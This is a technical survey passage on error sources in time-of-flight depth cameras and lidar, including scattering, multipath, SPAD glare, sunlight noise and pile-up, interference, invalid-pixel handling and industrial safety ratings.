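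Some cameras misjudge the distance to dark surfaces even without stray light. To separate the two causes of error, Fürsattel and colleagues measured a flat black board with a white sheet in the middle, then a white board with a black middle. If darkness itself causes the error, the black area should shift the same way both times. If scattering causes it, light from the white area should shift the black area's measured distance towards that of the white area. The middle of a flat board is slightly nearer to the camera than its edges, so the black edges should read too near and the black middle too far. On the CamCube 3.0, black areas read about 3.5 cm nearer than white ones in both tests, which points to darkness. On the Kinect v2, the black middle shifted away from the camera, towards the distance of its white surroundings, which points to scattering.

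Because this error arises in the camera, an engineer can measure part of it in advance. Du, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibration Method for Indirect Time-of-Flight Cameras to Eliminate Internal Scattering Interference*, modelled the stray light as one extra phasor and subtracted it. Two of the model's three constants set how much light a normally exposed and an overexposed foreground scatter, and the third sets the phase delay. They fitted the constants with a white cube 20 to 30 cm from the camera and a black curtain at 1 m, then tested them on six scenes that included a human hand. The average depth error fell from 39% to 10.4% at normal exposure and from 47.5% to 12.4% with overexposure. The software must first locate the affected part of the image, which it cannot do reliably if the background is overexposed or the foreground is completely saturated.

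### Recovering the separate paths

For multipath in the scene, the usual model-based approach is to measure at several frequencies and work backwards to the individual returns. Suppose a sensor uses 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 MHz. With each step up in frequency, the phasor of a surface at 2.0 m turns by a fixed 96°, and the phasor of a surface at 3.0 m turns by 144°. If C₁ to C₅ are the measured sums of the two phasors, they obey

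Cₖ₊₂ = p·Cₖ₊₁ − q·Cₖ,

with the same p and q at every step. The software solves for p and q, then finds the two roots of w² − pw + q = 0. The angles of the roots are 96° and 144°, which give back the 2.0 m and 3.0 m. The strengths follow from a set of linear equations. This is Prony's method, the basis of *SPUMIC*. Since the distance depends on the turn between neighbouring frequencies, the method also unwraps the phase, up to the range set by the frequency spacing.

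Kirmani and colleagues first test whether there is multipath. They arrange the phasors in a small matrix that has rank 1 for a single path and a higher rank for several. Noise obscures the rank, so they use the ratio of the matrix's two largest singular values, which is near zero for one path. In the simulated wedge, this ratio closely tracked the size of the multipath error, and the correction reduced the mean squared error by a factor of about 28 compared with a single 11 MHz measurement. The fold of the wedge remained difficult because the two paths there have nearly the same length, so the two roots almost coincide and a little noise moves them a long way.

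In *Resolving Multipath Interference in Kinect*, Bhandari, Feigin and colleagues (2015) extended the approach to any number of paths. They proved that, without noise, 2K + 1 frequencies are enough to recover the distances and strengths of K paths, and they demonstrated the method on a Kinect for Xbox One. Five frequencies are therefore enough for two paths, while the three that the Kinect v2 normally uses guarantee recovery of only one.

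The method fails unless the light arrives by a few distinct paths. The 2014 paper on frequency diversity explicitly excludes scattering within a volume, such as fog or a translucent material, because the light then returns from a continuous range of depths. A matt corner causes a similar problem, since light reaches the pixel from every point on the opposite wall. Software that assumes two paths will return two distances even if there were three paths, and both may be wrong.

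*SRA* (2014), a paper on fast multipath removal, relaxes the requirement that light take only a few exact paths. Its model lists a strength for every candidate distance and assumes that the list is sparse (nearly all zeros) or compressible (well approximated by a few large entries). This allows a mirror-like reflection and a diffuse one in the same pixel. Many such lists can fit the measurements, so the software looks for one whose strengths have a small sum (L1 optimisation). This problem can be solved for its global optimum even with considerable noise, whereas some other searches can get stuck on a poor answer. The paper reports accurate depth in scenes with more than two mirror-like paths, and with mixed reflections, where competing methods failed.

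A preference for small sums helps only if the measurements rule out simpler explanations. In the earlier example, the true answer has strengths of 1 and 0.3, which sum to 1.3. A single false surface at 2.22 m with a strength of 1.22 also fits the 20 MHz measurement, so with that frequency alone the optimisation would return the false surface. Adding 60 MHz removes that option, because no single surface fits both measurements.

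In *Multipath Interference Suppression in Indirect Time-of-Flight Imaging*, Du, Deng and colleagues (2025) separated paths with a single modulation frequency. This does not contradict the 2014 result, which concerns sinusoidal light. Their light is on for only 5% of each cycle, and a train of such short flashes contains many multiples of its basic frequency. The idealised matrix printed in the paper describes a pure sine wave, so its columns are all multiples of one another and it could not separate distances. The researchers used a matrix measured from the real waveform.

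To build the table, the researchers moved a target from 30 cm to 130 cm in 1 mm steps and recorded the response at each distance under 20 phase settings, with four images per setting. The software searches this table for the few distances whose responses add up to the measured one. It first groups similar responses and restricts the search to one group, which makes the result more stable. In tests, the mean absolute error was 3.76 mm for a room corner and 3.72 mm for a wall behind glass, lower than for two neural networks and two older compressed-sensing methods. The root mean square errors, which weight large errors more heavily, were 15.24 mm and 10.64 mm. Since these are about three to four times the mean errors, most pixels were probably very accurate and a small share had large errors.

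Two scenes are a narrow test, and the table covers only the calibrated metre of depth. The method also assumes sparse returns, so it should fail in fog, as the others do. It needs many more samples than the usual four, so moving objects have more time to corrupt the measurement. Other researchers train neural networks to remove multipath, which avoids an explicit list of paths but makes the correction depend on the training scenes.

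### Glare in solid-state lidar

Scattering inside the sensor is also becoming a problem for vehicle lidar. A solid-state lidar with an array of SPADs has one lens in front of thousands of pixels, like a camera. Road signs, number plates, traffic cones and safety vests contain retroreflectors, whose returns are so strong that a tiny stray fraction can look like a real object. In *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026), Gump, Henley and colleagues measured this glare on a commercial sensor and developed a correction.

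They describe glare with the equation

y(u,t) = Σ a(u,v)·x(v,t) + η(u,t),

where x(v,t) is the light that pixel v should receive at time t, y(u,t) is what arrives at pixel u, and η is noise. The sum runs over all pixels v. The glare spread function, a(u,v), is the share of light meant for pixel v that lands on pixel u. It depends on the sensor alone, so one set of measurements should serve for every scene.

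The stray light travels only slightly farther inside the lens, too little for the sensor to measure the delay. Glare from a stop sign 20 m away therefore appears in the surrounding pixels as a surface at 20 m. If those pixels cover empty air, the glare creates a phantom object. Gump and colleagues give the example of an overhead motorway sign that produces a phantom wall and makes an automated car brake. If the pixels cover a real but dim object, the glare can form the taller peak, and a lidar that reports only the tallest peak then misses the real object, which could be a child standing under the stop sign.

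To measure the glare spread function, the researchers switched off the lidar's laser and shone a small infrared torch at the sensor from 49 directions. The steady torchlight spread over all the time bins, which kept any one bin from overflowing. The correction then has four steps:

1. For each pixel, the software finds the three strongest peaks in the histogram.
2. It corrects the brightest peaks for pile-up, the distortion that occurs when early photons block the recording of later ones. Without this step it would underestimate the sign's brightness and place the sign too near.
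3. It predicts how much glare each peak should contain, using the brightness of the other pixels, the glare spread function and how closely the peaks coincide in time.
4. It calculates how improbable the measured photon count would be if glare were the only source, and keeps the peak that glare explains least well.

The score in step 4 is C = −ln P(Y), where P(Y) is the binomial probability of counting Y photons from the predicted glare alone. Counts below the prediction score zero. If the predicted glare is 100 photons over 10,000 pulses, a count of 105 scores about 3 and a count of 200 scores about 43. The peak with 200 photons almost certainly contains light from a real surface. The method works even if the surface and the sign are equally far away, because the surface adds photons to the same peak.

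Gump and colleagues tested the method on scenes with a stop sign, a number plate, cones, a traffic drum and a safety vest. To get the true distances, they covered the reflective parts with black paper and tape and measured again. In the hardest scene, a black mannequin represented a child crossing the road, at the same depth as a stop sign and a drum. The uncorrected depth maps had false surfaces around the reflectors. The correction removed most of these and recovered the mannequin. It also suppressed the glare from a safety vest without erasing the person wearing it.

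Two alternatives did worse. The first, a method from photography applied separately to each instant of the recording, worked when a filter cut the laser light by a factor of 10,000 but failed at normal strength. Pile-up had shifted the sign's return earlier than its glare, so the method subtracted glare at the wrong moment. The second was a neural network that the researchers rebuilt from an earlier paper and trained on 300 synthetic examples with simple shapes such as octagons and rectangles. It performed poorly on cones and vests, whose shapes were not in its training data. *Learning to Suppress SPAD-based LiDAR Flare* (Zhu and Shen, 2026) also takes a learned approach to these artefacts, which exaggerate the outlines of bright objects.

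The physical model also depends on past conditions. Each sensor needs its own calibration, and dust, condensation or scratches on the lens could make the stored glare spread function inaccurate. The researchers had not yet tested the method outdoors, where sunlight adds background photons.

Older scanning lidars largely avoided glare through their construction. The Velodyne HDL-64E has two groups of 32 detectors with separate optics, and only one detector in each group is active at a time, a design its makers chose specifically to prevent glare from retroreflectors. Gump and colleagues point out that widely used driving datasets, such as KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, come from such lidars and therefore contain little glare. An obstacle detector trained on these recordings has few examples of phantom surfaces around road signs in its training data, and a solid-state lidar would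 produce many more of them. In Storkey's terms, moving the detector to that lidar would be a domain shift. Gump and colleagues did not test how much accuracy the detector would lose.

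## Ambient light: when the background swamps the signal

Sunlight contains infrared light at the wavelengths that ToF sensors emit, so some of it passes through a sensor's filter and reaches its pixels. As this background light increases, the measured distances first become noisier. Brighter light then saturates indirect ToF sensors by filling their charge stores. In photon-counting sensors, strong background light causes pile-up, which makes distant surfaces appear close.

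### More light, more noise

The random noise that sunlight leaves after the four-sample subtraction is called shot noise. Photons arrive at random times, so a pixel that collects N electrons on average will typically vary by about √N from one exposure to the next. As *Distance Measurement Error in Time-of-Flight Sensors Due to Shot Noise* points out, no circuit or signal processing can eliminate this variation. Li (2014), in *Time-of-Flight Camera*, a white paper from the chip maker Texas Instruments, approximates the resulting noise in the distance. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with earlier formulas, it is

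σ = c/(4√2·πf) · √(N_sig + N_bkg) / (m·N_sig)

where σ is the standard deviation of the distance. N_sig and N_bkg are the electrons that the sensor's own light and the background contribute to each sample. The demodulation contrast m is the fraction of the signal that rises and falls with the modulation.

The constants follow from the four-sample formula. Each sample has shot noise of √(N_sig + N_bkg), so the difference between two samples has √2 times as much. The signal contributes up to 2m·N_sig to each difference. Dividing the noise in the difference by this maximum gives the phase error in radians, and multiplying by c/(4πf) converts it to distance.

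Suppose a sensor modulates its light at 60 MHz with a contrast of 0.8 and collects 10,000 signal electrons per sample. In the dark, its depth noise is about 3.5 mm. A background of one million electrons raises that to about 35 mm. Averaging frames reduces this noise, unlike errors from wrapping or multipath, but returning to 3.5 mm takes about 100 frames. At 30 frames a second, that is more than three seconds, which a moving robot rarely has.

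Distance makes the problem worse. At twice the distance, the signal from the same surface falls to 2,500 electrons, but the background stays at one million because each pixel now covers a larger patch of the sunlit surface. The noise doubles to 7 mm in the dark but quadruples to 14 cm in the sun. Doubling the sensor's light output halves the noise in the sun but reduces it by only 29% in the dark. *Quantum-Noise Limited Distance Resolution of Optical Range Imaging Techniques* derives the same dependence on background and signal for triangulation and interferometry, so other optical ways of measuring distance have this weakness too.

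### Saturation

A pixel may not be able to hold a million electrons. According to a Microsoft blog post (2021), an indirect ToF camera needs to adjust its exposure to the surroundings only when the light is strong enough to fill the pixels' charge wells. Once a well is full, its sample stops rising, so the subtraction no longer cancels the background.

In the earlier example of a wall 2 m away, sunlight added 500 units to each sample, giving about 719, 741, 881 and 859. If each charge store holds only 730 units, the last three samples all stop at 730. The differences become 0 and −11, which gives a phase of 180° and a distance of 2.5 m. With a little more sunlight, all four stores fill, so both differences are zero and there is no phase to calculate.

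Saturation is usually easy to detect. The sensor can check whether a store is full, and in this example the calculated amplitude drops from 100 units to about 5. A shorter exposure prevents saturation but collects less signal. Some pixels contain circuits that remove the background charge during the exposure to make room for more signal, but the shot noise from the removed charge remains.

### Pile-up in photon-counting sensors

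A conventional SPAD lidar records at most one photon per laser pulse. After a detection, the SPAD needs a dead time of around 100 nanoseconds to recover, so an early background photon can block the laser light that follows. Gupta, Ingle and colleagues (2019), in *Photon-Flooded Single-Photon 3D Cameras*, give the probability of recording a photon in time bin i as

p_i = (1 − e^(−r_i)) · e^(−(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_(i−1)))

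where r_i is the average number of photons that arrive in that bin. The first factor is the chance that at least one photon arrives in bin i, and the second is the chance that none arrived earlier.

Suppose a lidar has 1,000 bins, each covering 1.5 cm of depth, and a surface 4.5 m away falls in bin 300. Each bin receives an average of 0.01 background photons per pulse, and the laser adds 0.1 in bin 300. Only about 5% of pulses reach bin 300 without an earlier detection. After 10,000 pulses, bin 300 contains about 52 counts and the first bin about 100, even though bin 300 received 11 times as much light. A sensor that picks the tallest bin would report a surface within about half a metre of itself. Firing more pulses would not help, because both counts would grow in proportion.

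Software can partly reverse the distortion. In the example, about 503 pulses reached bin 300 without a detection, and 52 of them produced one there. Coates's correction, a formula from 1968, uses these numbers to estimate the light that arrived as −ln(1 − 52/503) = 0.11, which is correct. But only about one pulse in 10,000 reaches bin 900 without a detection. If two pulses did and one produced a background count there, the formula would give 0.69, and the sensor would report a surface at 13.5 m. At long range, the correction therefore replaces a consistent bias with large random errors.

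Many vehicle lidars avoid pile-up because they use avalanche photodiodes, which are less sensitive than SPADs but keep responding after the first photon. In these sensors, steady background light only adds a constant offset and noise to the signal.

### Preventing pile-up

The simplest defence is to dim all the incoming light, usually until only 1–5% of laser pulses lead to a detection. This prevents pile-up but discards most of the signal. To strike a better balance, Gupta, Ingle and colleagues chose the amount of dimming that gives the last bin, which suffers most from pile-up, the best chance of recording a photon. If x is the average number of background photons per pulse, that chance is roughly proportional to x·e^(−x), which is greatest at x = 1, so the sensor should let in about one background photon per pulse.

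The example has ten background photons per pulse, so the best filter passes 10% of the light. Removing the other 90% raises the count in bin 300 from 52 to 81, because fewer early photons block the laser's return. The count in the first bin falls to 10.

The researchers tested this with a pulsed laser and a single-pixel SPAD. Their method reduced depth errors by up to a factor of ten compared with no dimming or the usual rule. One scene was lit at 15,000 lux, well below the 100,000 lux or so of direct sun, and an electronic delay added 15 m to the measured distance to imitate a long-range lidar. The method also improved depth maps from a neural network, but they trained a separate copy of the network for each combination of light level and dimming. The experiment therefore did not test how a network trained in dim light performs in bright light.

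The sensor chooses the dimming by first measuring the background for a few cycles with its laser off. It has no equally direct way to measure the conditions that cause wrapping and multipath errors. A depth network that works from photographs also has no equivalent of the laser-off measurement to show how far a new scene differs from its training conditions.

*Asynchronous Single-Photon 3D Imaging* (Gupta, Ingle and Gupta, 2019) describes a way to avoid pile-up without dimming the light. Normally the detector starts listening when the laser fires, so photons in early bins are always more likely to be detected. The new method starts the detector at a different point in each laser cycle, spacing the starting points evenly across the depth range so that every bin comes near the start in some cycles. Software then puts the photons back in the right bins, where the laser's return adds up and the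 background spreads out evenly. A simpler version restarts the detector as soon as its dead time ends, so the random arrival of photons varies the starting point. In simulations and experiments, depth measurements were up to ten times as accurate as with earlier methods.

Even spacing spends most of the measurement on depths where there is no surface. Po, Pediredla and Gkioulekas (2021), in *Adaptive Gating for Single-Photon 3D Imaging*, instead used the photons already recorded to decide when to switch the detector on:

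1. The software gives every depth a probability, which can be equal at first.
2. It draws one depth at random according to these probabilities and switches the detector on at the matching time.
3. When the detector records a photon, the software updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule and the pile-up model.
4. It repeats the process, and the starting times gradually settle near the true depth.

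With this random draw, called Thompson sampling, the software still sometimes tries other depths. Outdoors in strong sunlight, the method had about a third of the depth error of conventional methods for the same measurement time. A version that stops measuring a point once its depth estimate is certain enough tripled the frame rate and still had a lower error.

The table applies these approaches to the surface in bin 300. It gives average counts after 10,000 pulses, calculated from the pile-up formula and ignoring dead time.

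| Method | Count in bin 300 | Highest average count in any other bin |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 52 | 100 |
| Dimming to 0.1% of the light (the 1% rule) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Dimming to 10% of the light | 81 | 10 |
| Evenly spaced starting times | 105 | 10 |
| Detector always starts at bin 300 | 1,042 | 89 |

The 1% rule fails here even though the surface's bin has the highest average count, because among a thousand bins that average 0.1 counts, a few will contain two or more by chance. The last row shows the ideal that adaptive gating approaches as its depth estimate improves.

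Po and colleagues' software can also start with unequal probabilities, based on nearby points or a colour photograph. Good starting guesses save time, but they rely on an assumption about the scene. If a photograph suggests the wrong depth, the detector may need more photons to correct the error than it would have needed with no guess.

### Filters, wavelengths and short pulses

Other defences reduce the background before it reaches the detector. A narrow optical filter blocks sunlight outside the sensor's wavelengths. Halving the range of wavelengths the filter passes roughly halves the background, but that range must still cover the laser's wavelength, which drifts with temperature.

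Designers can also choose a wavelength at which sunlight is weaker. Yasutomi and Kawahito (2022), in *Lock-in Pixel Based Time-of-Flight Range Imagers*, note that air absorbs enough sunlight to make it 2.3 times weaker at 940 nm than at 860 nm. If everything else stayed the same, this would reduce background noise by about a third. However, silicon is less sensitive at 940 nm, so the sensor also detects less of its own light. The noise formula implies that the change helps only if the sensor keeps more than about 43% of its sensitivity at 860 nm. Analog Devices' *Time of Flight System Design* attributes outdoor operation to sensitivity at 940 nm and to the power and efficiency of the light source. Some lidars use wavelengths near 1,550 nm, which ordinary silicon detectors can't detect, so they need detectors made of another material.

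Eye-safety rules limit how much light a sensor can emit, but it can concentrate that light in short pulses. If it emits a hundredth as many pulses and makes each a hundred times brighter, the total signal is the same. The pixel then needs to collect light for only a hundredth of the time, which cuts the background by a factor of 100 and its shot noise by a factor of 10. In the calculations in *Distance Measurement Error in Time-of-Flight Sensors Due to Shot Noise*, spacing 50-nanosecond pulses 50 microseconds apart instead of 0.5 reduced the noise, even though the sensor received fewer pulses.

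Short pulses reduce the range of a simple indirect sensor, which compares how much of the returning pulse falls into two neighbouring time windows. With 10-nanosecond pulses, the comparison covers only 1.5 m of depth. Yasutomi and Kawahito describe pixels with seven windows, which can cover six times that depth, or 9 m, in one exposure.

### Cameras tested in sunlight

Many published accuracy figures come from tests that exclude sunlight. Fürsattel and colleagues compared their eight cameras in a dark room. Kurillo, Hemingway and colleagues drew the curtains to block direct sunlight in *Evaluating the Accuracy of the Azure Kinect and Kinect v2* (2022). Excluding sunlight makes it easier to compare cameras, but the results do not show how the cameras perform outdoors.

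In *Kinect Range Sensing*, Sarbolandi, Lefloch and Kolb (2015) measured how background light affects a Kinect v2 prototype. They placed it 1.2 m from a white wall, lit the wall with up to three 400-watt halogen lamps and recorded 200 frames at each light level. Below 6 µW/cm², the noise stayed under 4 mm at the centre of the image and partway to the corner. Above 10 µW/cm², which is about what they estimated their meter would read for direct summer sun on a white surface, the noise rose to about 22 mm at the centre, 12 mm partway out and 42 mm in the corner.

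From 6 to 20 µW/cm², the highest level tested, shot noise from the background should grow by a factor of at most 1.8. The measured noise grew by a factor of at least three, so something else must have contributed. The researchers suspected that the camera's own light was saturating the centre of the image. Microsoft's unpublished processing could also have contributed. The original Kinect, which projects a pattern of dots instead of timing light, showed little change in noise up to 1 µW/cm² but stopped giving valid depths above that level. The Kinect v2 kept producing distances throughout the test, so software using them would need to detect the growing noise.

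The newer Azure Kinect also performed poorly outdoors. Tölgyessy and colleagues pointed it at a test plate, first with the camera facing the sun and then with the sun shining on the plate. The wide-field mode was too noisy to use. The narrow-field mode gave acceptable data only within 1.5 m, although its specified range in the setting they used is 5.46 m. Even within 1.5 m, about 0.3% of the measurements were false, equivalent to roughly 280 points in a full image, compared with none indoors. False measurements increased quickly with distance. The camera also placed points in the empty air around the plate, which an obstacle detector could mistake for real objects. Direct sun caused little flare outside the spot where the sun appeared in the image, although low sun can blind ordinary cameras on vehicles.

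A camera that works well in one outdoor task can fail in another. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes a Basler 850 nm ToF camera that had worked well in varied light when pointed up at the underside of an orchard canopy, so the developers expected it to cope with sunlight when they tried it for navigation. It returned no depth for many posts and trunks within its range, and they judged it unacceptable for detecting obstacles. They did not report a test that separated the effect of sunlight from other causes, such as the reflectivity of the posts. The missing depths were detectable as gaps, but a navigation system that treats gaps as free space could still drive into a post.

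Learned corrections developed for indoor scenes can also work less well outdoors. *MPI Planar Correction of Pulse Based ToF Cameras* (2023) describes a network, developed mainly for indoor scenes, that corrects distorted flat surfaces. On a mobile robot outdoors, the camera's view of a concrete floor was noisy, and the network improved it less than it did indoors. The researchers attributed this to strong sunlight and the small number of outdoor training images. The test could not show whether the sun had destroyed information that no network could recover, or whether more outdoor training images would have been enough to fix the problem.

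Photon-counting sensors designed for outdoor use can measure much farther. The chip in *A 320x240 SPAD dToF Flash LiDAR sensor combining TDC and multi-time-gating* produced a depth image of a statue 21.7 m away in 100,000 lux. At a reduced resolution of 160 × 120 pixels, the image was visibly less noisy, even though the background light had risen to 130,000 lux. However, a robot using the lower resolution may miss thin objects such as wires and posts.

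### Interference from other sensors

Another ToF sensor can cause errors that sunlight does not, because its light is modulated too. If two indirect ToF cameras use exactly the same modulation frequency and their exposures overlap, the second camera's light adds another phasor, as a multipath return does. This changes the measured distance as well as the noise. If their frequencies differ by 100 kHz, the extra phasor turns 100 times during a one-millisecond exposure and averages out, leaving only the shot noise from the second camera's light.

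Users of the Kinect v2 cannot change its modulation frequencies. Sarbolandi and colleagues placed two of the cameras half a metre apart, facing a wall 1.2 m away. In most frames, the error stayed below 5 mm. In about a quarter of them, it rose to as much as 19.3 mm, and up to 22.7% of pixels became invalid. The bad periods recurred at a nearly constant rate, probably because the two cameras ran on separate clocks and drifted in and out of step. A short test could fall entirely within a good period and miss the problem.

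Camera makers can prevent this by synchronising the cameras to take turns or by cancelling the interfering light inside each pixel, according to Analog Devices. Taking turns requires the cameras to communicate, which is practical on one robot but harder among vehicles from different makers.

If another lidar fires at the same rate as a pulsed lidar, its light arrives at the same point in every cycle and forms a false peak in the histogram. If its rate differs, the light spreads across the histogram and raises the background. Varying the interval between pulses, as in Pacala's patent application, has the same effect. An attacker can also create false objects by aiming timed pulses at a lidar.

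## How sensors flag bad measurements and how safety rules set limits

A ToF camera usually tests each pixel before reporting a distance, and marks the pixel as invalid if it fails. The tests use quantities the camera has already measured or calculated, such as the amplitude and the readings at different frequencies. The camera can therefore flag an error only if it makes at least one of these quantities look abnormal.

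### How the Azure Kinect rejects a pixel

The Azure Kinect sends raw infrared images to a computer, where software converts them to a depth map and gives every rejected pixel a depth of 0. Microsoft's *Azure Kinect DK depth camera* lists five reasons for rejecting a pixel:

- It lies outside the area that the camera's own light covers.
- Its infrared signal is saturated.
- Its signal is too weak to give a depth.
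- A filter identifies it as an outlier.
- It seems to have received light from more than one object, as often happens in corners and at the edges of objects.

The list, which may be incomplete, has no entry for wrapped distances. The multipath check is also imperfect. Microsoft says multipath is only partly mitigated and excludes it from the camera's specified systematic error.

### What the checks catch and miss

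The table applies the physics of the earlier sections to the checks that indirect ToF cameras commonly use.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amplitude too low? | Noisy readings from dark or distant surfaces, and many wrapped readings | A wrapped reading from a retroreflector, and multipath that strengthens the signal |
| Is a charge store full? | Saturation by sunlight or a bright object nearby | Sunlight that adds noise without filling the store |
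| Does C₀ + C₂ equal C₁ + C₃? | Movement between the four samples | Multipath and wrapping |
| Do the frequencies agree? | Many multipath errors, and wrapping within the combined range | Mirrors, very short detours and objects beyond the combined range |
| Do neighbouring pixels agree? | Isolated false points | A false surface that covers many pixels |

The third check works because both sums equal twice the offset. In the earlier example of a wall 2 m away, the sums are 219 + 381 and 241 + 359, which both equal 600. If a person steps in front of the wall after the second sample, the sums will usually differ. Some industrial cameras use a symmetry test of this kind to detect motion, though strong noise can also trigger it. Multipath passes the test because the merged returns give samples as symmetrical as those from a single surface.

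Comparing frequencies is the most informative check for multipath. Xu (2020), in the Microsoft patent *Time of Flight Camera*, describes comparing both phase and amplitude. If the light takes a single path, the phases at two frequencies should have the same ratio as the frequencies. The amplitudes should be equal once the software has corrected for how strongly the camera responds at each frequency. To do this, it divides each amplitude by the average of the brightest pixels, assuming they receive mostly direct light.

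In the earlier multipath example, a surface at 2.0 m had a second return with a relative strength of 0.3, on a path that read 1.0 m longer. The ratio of the phases at 60 and 20 MHz should be 3, but the second return reduces it to 2.83, a 6% change. The amplitude ratio falls from 1 to 0.64, a 36% change. This fits Xu's observation that the amplitude ratio is generally more sensitive to multipath. If the second path reads only 5 cm longer, the amplitude ratio changes by about 0.1%. Noise would easily hide that change, so the 1.2 cm depth error would go undetected.

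Xu's method then turns the ratios into a score for how likely the pixel is to be free of multipath:

P ∝ exp[−½ (X − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (X − μ)]

Here X is the list of measured ratios, μ is the list expected from a single path, and Σ describes how much the ratios normally vary and how they vary together. The score falls as the ratios get further from their expected values, relative to this normal variation. The camera still needs a cut-off score below which it rejects the pixel.

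### Choosing the cut-off

A stricter confidence cut-off removes more bad measurements but also more good ones. Basler's *Confidence Threshold*, a guide to this setting on its ToF cameras, gives no general rule for choosing the value and advises users to experiment. A value chosen by experiment in one building will suit the lighting and materials there but can fail elsewhere, much as a trained network can. The sensor maker ifm recommends testing its noise filter in strong sunlight and on wet surfaces, and warns that combining it with a second filter can reject too many pixels.

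Adjusting a filter to prevent one error can allow another. Basler's *Ambiguity Filter* describes a filter that extends the unambiguous range of the company's blaze cameras from 10 m to 30 m. Multipath or stray light can make this filter remove correct depths. Basler recommends weakening the filter in that case, but a weaker filter detects wrapped readings less reliably.

Outlier filters can also delete real objects. Basler's *Outlier Removal* keeps a pixel only if enough pixels in its 3×3 block have similar depths. Suppose a vertical wire one pixel wide hangs 2 m in front of a wall. At most three pixels in any block show the wire, so a filter that requires four will erase it. The same filter keeps a wrapped image of a whole wall, because neighboring pixels have similar depths even though those depths are wrong.

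Sunlight can degrade the measurements well before the camera flags them. Basler's *Ambient Light Robustness* reports that noise rises by a factor of seven near the specified limit of 12.8 W/m², beyond which the sensor saturates. The camera's intensity image does not show the background light growing brighter, so the only visible warning is more noise, and the failure can seem sudden to someone watching the image.

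### When software reads a hole as free space

An invalid pixel, marked with a 0, leaves a hole in the depth map that the next program has to handle. If that program treats the 0 as a distance, it can create a false obstacle. For example, averaging three readings of 2 m with one 0 gives 1.5 m, where there is nothing.

Open Robotics' *Informational Distance Measurements*, a convention for the widely used Robot Operating System, uses three special values in place of a distance. Minus infinity means an object is too close to measure, plus infinity means there is probably no object within range, and NaN ("not a number") marks an invalid measurement.

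NaN can still cause trouble because every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. A program that accepts only readings between the minimum and maximum range will reject NaN, but one that rejects only readings below the minimum or above the maximum will accept it as a valid distance.

The difference between "nothing there" and "no information" matters most when a robot maps free space. Lin's *Costmap clearing part 2* describes a student robot whose map kept showing obstacles after they had gone. Lin replaced most of the NaN readings with 9.9 m, just under the sensor's maximum range, and the robot then cleared old obstacles immediately. But if a black cabinet produced a NaN, the same change would make the robot treat nearly 10 m ahead as free space.

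A ToF sensor often cannot distinguish "too far" from "no information", because an empty hall and a black cabinet can both return too little light. In *Can the ToF sensor differentiate between out of range and no information*, a post on the forum of drone electronics maker ModalAI, oasisartisan (2026) pointed out that only "too far" means the space in front of a robot is empty.

Some cameras fill gaps in the depth image before the robot's software receives it. Basler (2023) added a feature to its blaze cameras that fills them using the depths of neighbouring pixels, and switched it on by default. This makes the image smoother, but it can replace a flagged error with an unflagged one. If a narrow black post returns too little light, the filter could give its pixels the depth of the wall behind it.

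### A camera with a safety rating

Safety equipment should stop the machine when depth data is missing. SICK's *safeVisionary2* (2024), the operating instructions for an industrial ToF camera, describes a protective field, a 3D zone that the user defines in front of a machine or vehicle. When the camera detects an object there, it switches off its safety outputs, and the machine's controller must then end the dangerous movement. The camera's log also lists invalid measurements as a cause of shutdowns. Possible reasons for these measurements include overexposure, underexposure, reflectors and dust.

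The camera has performance level c, the middle of five levels in ISO 13849, a standard for safety-related machine controls. Its rated probability of a dangerous failure is 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 143 years of continuous operation. These ratings cover equipment failures, not the chance that a spotlight or reflector will cause a working camera to measure incorrectly. SICK addresses those risks by restricting how customers use the camera.

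The camera is rated for 3,000 lux of ambient light and typically tolerates 10,000. Direct sun is far brighter, and SICK rules out outdoor use. Indoors, installers should keep direct sunlight, halogen spotlights and other infrared sources out of the detection zone.

**Reflective and transparent surfaces.** Strong retroreflectors and spotlights can impair detection. If either is in the detection zone and the protective field extends 1.5 m or more from the camera, the field must be at least 70 cm high. Operators of mobile robots should avoid retroreflectors in and beside the driving area. The camera does not detect transparent objects at all.

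The camera can measure up to 16 m, but its protective field normally ends at 2 m. This limit drops to 1.6 m for detecting an arm and 1 m for a hand. A special mode extends the field to 4 m for detecting whole bodies. Warning fields, which have no safety rating, can reach 7.3 m.

SICK adds 65 mm to the protective field to allow for measurement error. At 2 m, the typical systematic error is 20 mm, and the random error for a surface that reflects only 4% of the light has a standard deviation of 12 mm. The allowance therefore covers the systematic error plus 3.75 standard deviations.

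These limits also restrict how fast a vehicle can drive. SICK calculates the length of the protective field as

S_L = S_A + T_Z + Z_F + Z_B + C

where S_A is the stopping distance, T_Z is the 65 mm tolerance and C is 70 mm when the camera must detect legs. Z_F and Z_B allow for low ground clearance and worn brakes.

Suppose a vehicle needs 60 cm to brake from 1 m/s. It travels another 10 cm while its controller reacts and 15.7 cm while the camera confirms the object in four successive images. If Z_F and Z_B total 11 cm, the field must be 1.10 m long. At 1.5 m/s, the braking distance grows to 1.35 m and the field to 1.98 m, almost the full 2 m. The vehicle cannot safely go much faster, even though the camera can measure objects much farther away. The calculation assumes that a person in the vehicle's path notices the danger and stands still.

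Requiring four detections instead of one helps prevent insects and welding sparks from stopping the vehicle, but it increases the response time from 55 to 157 milliseconds.

When the camera detects an internal fault, it switches off all its safety outputs and locks until someone restarts it. Heavy dirt on its front screens also switches off the outputs. In a mode that keeps vehicles from driving over edges, the camera compares the floor ahead with a stored reference. A very dark or shiny floor can look like an opening, causing a false alarm that stops the vehicle. SICK's *safeVisionary2* brochure (2023) adds that two cameras together can reach the higher performance level d for this function on service robots.

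The camera also supplies ordinary depth data for navigation, but SICK forbids customers to use this data for safety. The camera's safety rating therefore does not cover a learned obstacle detector that runs on this data.

### Hazards without a broken part

A lidar that reports a road sign at 20 m instead of 80 m may be working as designed. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in cars, covers faults such as broken components and software errors. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise without such faults. It applies only to road vehicles, so it does not cover indoor robots.

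The standard attributes such a hazard to a functional insufficiency and a triggering condition. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the scene that causes the insufficiency to produce the hazard. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's low accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever causes it to misread that sign.

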